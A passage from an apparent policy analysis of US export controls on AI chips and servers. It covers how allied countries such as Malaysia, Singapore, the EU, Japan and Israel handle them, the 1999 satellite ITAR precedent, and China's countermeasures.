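Malaysia's government now plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the requirement will apply only to GPUs subject to American export controls. If officials follow the US chip list, a data centre full of exempt gaming cards would have no GPU imports to report. The ministry doesn't yet know who the Chinese customers are, and some data centre operators don't either. Many provide only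 space and power, and their contracts often require confidentiality.

Singapore has its own strategic goods controls, although its prosecutors have brought the server cases as fraud. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while only 1 per cent of the chips ended up in use there. Inspecting Singapore's data centres would therefore miss nearly all the trade billed to Singapore, and it can also miss problems inside the data centres. Singapore helped US officials inspect Megaspeed on site in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026.

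Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit from their own government to supply them. Taiwanese authorities have also pursued a case over 74 complete servers. Taiwan can therefore use its own law against diversion even when nobody involved is American.

South Korea's best-known chip prosecutions concern stolen know-how. In 2023, prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with taking factory plans in order to build a copy in China. When the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it used the foreign direct product rule to cover Samsung and SK Hynix instead of waiting for South Korea to impose a matching ban. South Korean customs officers may stop a falsely declared package, but it is much harder for them to stop one that is correctly declared and violates only American law.

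### Whose law covers a server

Most American allies coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on a common list of sensitive goods. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan are not members but base their own lists largely on the same entries. The common list covers some powerful computers, but governments wrote that entry with scientific supercomputers in mind, and it measures speed at 64-bit precision, which AI rarely uses.

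A computer is on the list if it exceeds 70 "weighted teraflops". This means trillions of 64-bit calculations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Each H100 performs about 34 trillion, so even at the lower weight a server with eight of them scores

8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82.

Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware from the newer B300. A server with eight B300s performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit calculations per second and scores at most 9. This measure therefore controls the older server but not the newer one, which is several times better for AI. Allied governments that rely on this entry will lose the ability to monitor AI servers as Nvidia's customers replace their H100s.

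The European Union went somewhat further in 2025, when it added some advanced computing chips and assemblies to its export control list. Exporters need authorisation to send listed goods outside the EU, but national governments issue it, so practice can vary between member states.

A general note to the EU's control list also bars exporters from defeating a control by exporting an unlisted product that contains a listed component, if the component is the product's "principal element" and can feasibly be removed. Officials weigh the component's quantity, its value and the know-how involved. A server whose AI chips make up 80 per cent of its price would clearly meet that test if the chips were listed. Most cars, and a hospital scanner whose chips make up 24 per cent of its price, probably would not.

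A principal-element rule is narrower than a see-through rule but broader than a list of named products, because it can apply to a machine that nobody thought of in advance. It would cover a supposed DNA sequencer that contained eight H100s. However, it creates uncertainty for companies, which have to judge what the principal element of their product is, and officials may disagree after the product has shipped.

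### Japan, the Netherlands and the price of cooperation

Japan and the Netherlands have focused their export controls mainly on chipmaking equipment. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment for most destinations, and in September the Dutch government did the same for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands because they had suitable controls of their own. It did not exempt equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

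It would be hard for BIS to offer allies the same bargain for laptops and robots. Only a few companies make advanced lithography machines, and their home governments know them well, whereas hundreds of companies make products with a capable processor. An allied government would have to pass new laws and hire people to license exports of those products before BIS had any reason to grant an exemption.

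Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matched the American controls on rented computing. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company Tencent was using most of about 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips run by a Japanese company, Datasection. If the chips are B200s, with a TPP of 36,000 each, they total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit that BIS introduced a year later. Japan is not among the five countries, so a buyer still doesn't need a licence simply for being in Japan, but it does need one if it plans to serve a Chinese company on this scale.

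Allies can also face Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner was on the American Entity List. The Dutch minister said he acted because of mismanagement. Court documents later showed that American officials had pressed for changes to Nexperia's management, because the new Affiliates Rule would otherwise cover the company. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers were running short of parts that cost a few cents each. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule.

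### Israeli chip designers

The November rule also affects allies through the presumption foundries must apply to advanced chips. Israeli designers cannot get "authorized" status, so each must be individually "approved". BIS's first list of approved designers included no Israeli companies.

The licensing burden depends little on how powerful the chip is. The Hailo-8, an Israeli processor for cameras and other small devices, performs 26 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 208, about 4 per cent of the main limit. Until BIS approves its designer, a chip like this made on a 16-nanometre process can need a licence to be shipped to any country. Large American companies with engineers in Israel, such as Nvidia and Intel, avoid the problem because the test is based on where a company has its headquarters.

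Holland & Knight predicts immediate disruption based on its reading of the rule, but it is too early to say how many companies will be affected. BIS could prevent most of the damage by approving established Israeli designers quickly. If approvals are slow, start-ups will have good reason to move their headquarters to California. That would satisfy BIS, but the Israeli government would be unlikely to welcome it.

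### Whether wider controls would cost allied support

Opponents of controlling every device with a capable chip argue that such a rule would apply to many more foreign manufacturers, who would come to resent or avoid American parts. They say this would help rival suppliers and leave the United States with less influence over the trade than it had before.

Few companies build AI servers in volume, but controls on devices that contain AI chips could affect hundreds of companies that make laptops, cars, cameras and robots, many of them in allied countries. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, for example, use Nvidia's computers in some of their cars. The amount of work for these companies would depend on the rule's design. A licence requirement only for China would mainly affect companies that export there, while a worldwide requirement would affect nearly all of them.

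The controls are also likely to cause resentment, but that doesn't mean manufacturers will change suppliers. A manufacturer will redesign its product only if it can use another part and doing so would free it from the American rules.

### The satellite precedent

Both these conditions seemed to hold when the United States tightened its controls on satellites. Alarmed that American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list in March 1999. Under the see-through rule for arms exports, one American component could stop a European company from launching its satellite on a cheap Chinese rocket.

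The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without listed American parts. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Satellite makers could now advertise a product as "ITAR-free", and American component makers lost customers who had no complaints about their products.

The cost of the controls to American industry is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, said the American share of the market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, and estimated lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. In a 2007 government survey, space companies attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls, less than a third of the association's annual figure.

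The share figures are a poor measure of the policy's effect. They start four years before the law changed, when American companies were winning orders for large satellite networks such as Iridium. Demand collapsed after the telecoms bust of 2000, and by then European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. A few large orders can also move the share by several points in a year. The controls surely did some harm, but nobody has cleanly separated it from the effects of these other factors.

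The ITAR-free satellite did not last either. In 2013 the State Department found that Aeroflex, an American company, had exported controlled components without proper licences, and some of them had ended up in satellites that Thales Alenia sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia stopped offering the product. By then Congress had allowed the government to relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list, though exports to China remained banned.

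The satellite precedent is weaker for AI chips in one important respect. A European satellite maker could avoid the arms rules by leaving out American parts, but a company that replaced Nvidia's AI chip with an equally powerful South Korean one made by TSMC would still be subject to the controls, because TSMC uses American tools. It would need a chip from a plant without such tools, and the most likely places to find one are in China. Controls on devices would therefore mostly help Chinese chipmakers, while the satellite controls helped French companies.

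### Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gives more recent evidence of what allies object to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented new licence exceptions as a way to make exports easier to places that raised no security concern. Only 18 allies and partners received nearly unrestricted access, however. Most other countries faced a limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027, which is roughly

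790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s

each, with higher allowances for approved companies and for governments that made agreements with Washington.

The top tier included ten EU members and excluded the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers complained that their country, a close military ally, deserved better treatment. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it cited damage to relations with the second-tier countries as one reason.

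It is hard to know how much the objections mattered, since a new administration had taken office and American chip companies also disliked the rule. Governments were angry that Washington had ranked them below their neighbours and limited what they could buy for themselves, not about controls on devices. Poland would face neither problem under a control on laptops sent to China, but Singapore would face both if the five-country requirement were extended to laptops.

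### Few substitutes for servers, many for devices

Supporters of strict controls reply that foreign buyers have no alternative to American suppliers. This is mostly right for AI servers, since the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips, such as AMD's and Google's, are also American. Huawei wants to sell its Ascend chips abroad, but it produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese customers want most of what it makes. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the project within about a day.

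The reply is much weaker for ordinary devices. Robot makers and carmakers can choose among several chip suppliers. Chinese companies such as Horizon Robotics already sell driving chips to foreign carmakers' Chinese joint ventures. Most of these products need far less performance than an H100 provides, so a Chinese factory two generations behind TSMC can often make a good enough chip. American leverage is therefore greatest for the products BIS already controls, and it shrinks as BIS adds more products to the list.

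A second, stronger reply is that uneven rules reward the least strict country. Smugglers can move from one transit country to another faster than BIS can write a rule. The shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and only Malaysia is among the five countries. Even if Singapore enforced its laws perfectly, the smuggling could just move to Mumbai. Lutnick's power to add countries helps, but he can use it only after somebody has noticed the new route, and each addition brings more complaints.

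This is a good argument for common rules on servers, but it is less persuasive for devices, because fewer governments will agree to a rule that covers more products. An agreement among the main transit countries to check where AI servers end up would probably stop more diversion than American export controls on laptops that none of those countries enforced.

### China's own restrictions

China condemned the November rule. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry warned of harm to supply chains and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

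Beijing has also been limiting purchases of American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those at an early stage of construction had to remove any foreign ones already installed. Export controls are therefore only part of the reason American companies lose sales in China. Beijing's limits also reduce what a strict American rule on AI servers would cost the United States, since some of the sales the rule prevented would not have happened anyway.

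China can answer controls on devices with controls on materials. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, so $2 worth in a $2,000 machine could have been enough. The comparable threshold under the American de minimis rule is generally 25 per cent. China suspended its rule a month later in the trade deal that also suspended the Affiliates Rule, but it had shown allied manufacturers that they might one day need permission from both the American and Chinese governments to sell the same product.
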